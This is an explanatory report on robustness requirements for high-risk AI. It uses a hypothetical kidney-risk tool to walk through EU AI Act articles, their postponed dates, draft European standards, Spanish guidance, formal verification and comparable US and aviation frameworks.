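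The kidney tool could fail safely by showing an error instead of a score. A backup could be a simple rule that alerts a doctor whenever creatinine rises by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours. But if the laboratory sends 0.35 in the wrong unit, the model and the backup rule will both miss the kidney failure, because they use the same number. A backup that uses only urine output would still work.

Paragraph 4 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Such a loop could develop with the kidney tool. If low scores led doctors to order fewer creatinine tests, the tool would fill in more missing results with the average of 1.0, which would keep those patients' scores low. The rule would not apply to the tool, however, because it no longer learns.

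Under paragraph 5, a system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must have measures against altered training data, altered pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. A potassium value that an attacker lowers to stop an alert is an adversarial example. The general requirement also covers ordinary software vulnerabilities, such as a parser that an attacker can crash with a malformed message.

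The FDA recommends fuzz testing by name, but a provider could comply with Article 15 of the EU AI Act without it if its other evidence were convincing. Still, a company would struggle to show that its parser is as resilient as possible if it had never tested the parser on malformed messages.

### From risk management to the technical file

*Article 9* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a risk management system that runs throughout the product's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them through design where technically feasible. It must address the rest through other controls, information and training. Any remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

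Providers must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before it goes on the market. The kidney tool's limit for unit errors, wrong outputs from at most 0.5% of affected records, is such a threshold if the team sets it before testing. The article gives no figures or confidence level, so the provider would have to justify both the 0.5% limit and the use of 600 tests without a wrong output to support it.

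Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The risk that a laboratory mislabels its units belongs in the file, even if the provider can't control the laboratory, because a delta check or a warning in the instructions could reduce that risk.

The instructions go to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires them to state the level of robustness that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect, along with known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Specifications for the input data are required only "when appropriate", but they would seem appropriate for any tool that reads laboratory values. A hospital would therefore receive information that it might otherwise have to request from the manufacturer.

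Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires a technical file for authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess products. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the file must contain, including test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, robustness metrics and test logs. The people responsible must date and sign every test report. The provider must also explain why its metrics suit the system, so a single accuracy figure for clean records would be weak evidence of how the system handles faulty ones.

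| Provision | Main reader | What the kidney tool's provider could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Authorities and notified bodies | Fault classes, thresholds, controls and residual risks |
| Article 13 | The hospital | Input specification, results on faulty records, and what happens when creatinine is missing |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Authorities and notified bodies | Signed injection-test reports, logs and the parser's fuzzing record |

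These provisions do not explicitly require proof that automatic corrections are safe. Annex IV mentions data cleaning, but in connection with training data. A harmful correction would still be a risk under Article 9, so the results of the paired test belong in the file.

### When the rules apply

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before many of those requirements were due to apply.

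| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, including medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a kidney tool before August 2, 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. A hospital that buys a tool in 2029 therefore can't assume that the company has the evidence described above. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed significantly.

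This exemption could discourage improvements. A company might postpone replacing a weak input check if the replacement would count as a significant change and bring the whole product under the Act.

### Medical devices and other products

The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, alongside those products' own safety laws. Most of the Act does not apply to products in Section B, and the EU has to build similar requirements into the rules for those sectors.

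Medical devices remain in Section A. The kidney tool would go through the usual medical-device assessment, and the notified body would check the AI requirements as part of it. The company can combine the risk management that Article 9 requires with its existing process. A risk file based on ISO 14971 could therefore be used for both laws if it covers the AI-specific faults.

The details may still change. By August 2, 2027, the European Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because a Section A law already gives equal or better protection. Article 15 is among the requirements it may limit. The Commission must also publish guidelines on avoiding duplicate work by August 1, 2027. Until then, a device maker can't be sure how much separate robustness evidence it will need.

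The 2026 regulation moved machinery to Section B. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by August 2, 2028.

Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, may provide the information in Annex IV on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The form reduces the paperwork but doesn't lower the level of robustness that Article 15 requires.

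A system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, automatically meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but it still needs evidence of robustness. This does not apply to the kidney tool, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

### The European standards

Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product which follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. This legal effect is called presumption of conformity, and draft standards do not have it. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are preparing three standards relevant to bad inputs.

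| Draft | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | In development in December 2025 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 12, 2027 |

The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), resembles the process that device makers already follow. The draft has clauses on test plans, test reports, verifying risk controls and evaluating residual risk. Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft does not specify what level is acceptable.

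The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, deals with attacks specific to AI. Its testing clauses cover poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality and the exploitation of models, and it requires testers to consider how much the attacker knows. It excludes conventional IT security, which affects fuzzing because a memory error in the kidney tool's parser is a conventional software fault. A company that followed only this draft could test the model against adversarial records without sending the parser a malformed message.

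### Interim advice from Spain

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, has published a guide to robustness with two invented examples. It is not binding, and AESIA wrote it before the EU changed the AI Act's dates. AESIA recommends that providers document the ranges of inputs and outputs, the expected response time and the minimum acceptable values of their robustness metrics. A system that cannot guarantee those values should be able to alert a person or shut down. AESIA also recommends testing on hardware that matches the final product's.

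One example is a system that helps police detect false crime reports. The testers select equal numbers of true and false reports, replace 5% of the words at random and check whether the answers stay stable. This is a metamorphic test, so it works only if the replacements preserve the meaning. In a 200-word report, the test replaces 10 words, and replacing a single "not" could reverse the meaning. Someone should read a sample of the altered reports before counting failures.

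The other example is a system that ranks employees for promotion, where missing information could disadvantage some of them. AESIA proposes an alert for every employee with less information than average. This would catch one incomplete file, but not a faulty connection that removed the same field from every file, because the average would fall too. Checking each file against a fixed list of required fields would catch both faults.

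The promotion system also uses data from employees with complete files to estimate the missing information, and produces an alternative ranking that includes these estimates. Keeping this ranking separate is safer than adding unmarked estimates to the original, because staff can see where the two differ. The provider would still need to test how often the estimates are wrong.

### Proofs about neural networks

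ISO/IEC 24029 is a voluntary international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, a standard from 2023, covers formal methods, which prove mathematically how a network behaves for every input in a given range.

AESIA's guide uses four properties from this work. Stability means the output changes only in a controlled way when the inputs vary within a given range. Sensitivity is how much the output may change. Relevance is how strongly each input affects the output. Reachability, which applies to systems that act repeatedly, is whether their decisions can lead to a goal or a failure.

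Interval analysis, a simple formal method, shows how a proof of stability works. Suppose a tiny version of the kidney model uses rescaled creatinine (c) and potassium (k):

score in % = 10 + 20 × max(0, c + k − 1)

For a patient with c = 0.8 and k = 0.8, the score is 22%. If measurement error can change each value by up to 0.1, both lie between 0.7 and 0.9. Their sum minus 1 then lies between 0.4 and 0.8, so the score must lie between 18% and 26%, within 4 points of the original. Testing 1,000 combinations of errors could not rule out a larger change for an untested combination.

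In a larger network, interval analysis can give limits that are too wide. For example, k − k is always zero, but a method that treats the two terms separately gets a range from −0.2 to 0.2. A score may therefore be stable even if the analysis fails to prove it. Formal methods also tend to need more computing power and memory than other tests.

Such a proof holds only near the patient record the team analysed. It does not test the parser, and it would not cover the unit error, because 0.35 is far from 3.96. Formal methods are therefore most useful for small measurement errors in valid inputs.

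### Is Article 15 too vague?

Legal scholars have criticised the AI Act's terminology as imprecise and incoherent. Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while Article 15(4) requires systems to be as resilient "as possible". Asking a nurse to confirm every value would make the kidney tool more resilient, but it would take hours each day. Read literally, Article 15(4) might require this, although Article 9 allows some residual risk, which supports a milder reading. Article 15(1) also requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but it does not specify whether they must also perform consistently across patients.

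The Act's division between accidents and attacks is also awkward. A potassium of 6.1 recorded as 5.1 falls under paragraph 4 if it was a typing error and paragraph 5 if it was sabotage by an outsider, but the tool receives the same record in both cases. Machine-learning researchers commonly use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks, whereas the Act places adversarial examples under cybersecurity.

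Some cases fit neither paragraph well. For example, a nurse who enters false urine outputs to silence alerts is acting deliberately but is not an unauthorised third party. Article 9 helps here because it requires the provider to consider foreseeable misuse.

Separating accidental errors from attacks has a practical basis because they require different tests. Testing with random errors shows how a system copes with ordinary damage, but an attacker looks for the one change that does the most harm. The same repair often works for both, so a provider should keep one list of fault classes and record whether each could arise by accident, on purpose or both.

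Defenders of the Act reply that a law covering so many products has to be general, and that standards will supply the detail. This argument is partly convincing, since a single failure rate could hardly suit both a kidney tool and a recruitment system, and the draft standards already describe processes and types of test. But prEN 18228 lets each provider decide what risk is acceptable, so two companies could set very different limits for similar tools. The EU itself cited the late standards as a reason for postponing the requirements, which suggests that the Act's text alone gives providers too little guidance.

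### Aviation, banking and the NIST framework

Aviation is in Section B, so its AI requirements will come through the sector's own rules. The 2026 regulation requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them. EASA planned a further proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

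EASA's earlier guidance on machine learning covers the operational design domain (the conditions in which a system is meant to operate) and learning assurance (evidence that developers trained and tested a model properly). Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA sets high-level objectives but gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into assurance evidence. Developers therefore have to decide how to define the domain and how to trace each part of it to the model. For a runway detector, they have to decide whether the domain includes images taken through a dirty camera lens.

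In 2011, long before the AI Act, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, advised banks to test models over a wide range of inputs, including extreme values, to find the acceptable range and the conditions in which a model becomes unstable or inaccurate. A credit model might be given an income of zero or $10 million, much as the kidney tool's testers try a creatinine of exactly 20. These tests use valid numbers, so they do not show what happens when the income field contains text. Regulators can revise such guidance, so a bank should confirm which edition is in force before relying on it.

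NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first published in 2023, is voluntary and applies to any sector. It recommends documenting a system's knowledge limits and showing that the system can fail safely, especially when it has to operate beyond them. The kidney tool can fail safely for a child, because an age rule rejects the record, but not for an adult with very little muscle, because nothing in the record reveals the problem. The documentation should therefore distinguish limits the system can detect from those only its users can recognise.

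The table compares these rules and documents, with FDA's requests for reference.

| Who | What they ask for | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| EU, in the AI Act | Resilience to faults and attacks, thresholds set before testing, signed test reports | Binding law, but not applicable until December 2, 2027 (Annex III) or August 2, 2028 (Annex I) |
| CEN and CENELEC | A risk management process and tests against AI-specific attacks | Drafts, and voluntary once final |
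| ISO and IEC, in the 24029 series | Methods for assessing neural networks, including formal proofs | Voluntary |
| AESIA | Documented input ranges, minimum robustness values, alerts or safe shutdown | Advice |
| EASA | Evidence that an AI system is trustworthy | Proposed specifications |
| US bank regulators, in 2011 | Tests with a wide range of inputs, including extreme values | Advice, open to revision |
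| NIST | Documented knowledge limits and safe failure beyond them | Voluntary |
| FDA | Fuzz testing and other evidence on malformed inputs | Advice, some of it still in draft |
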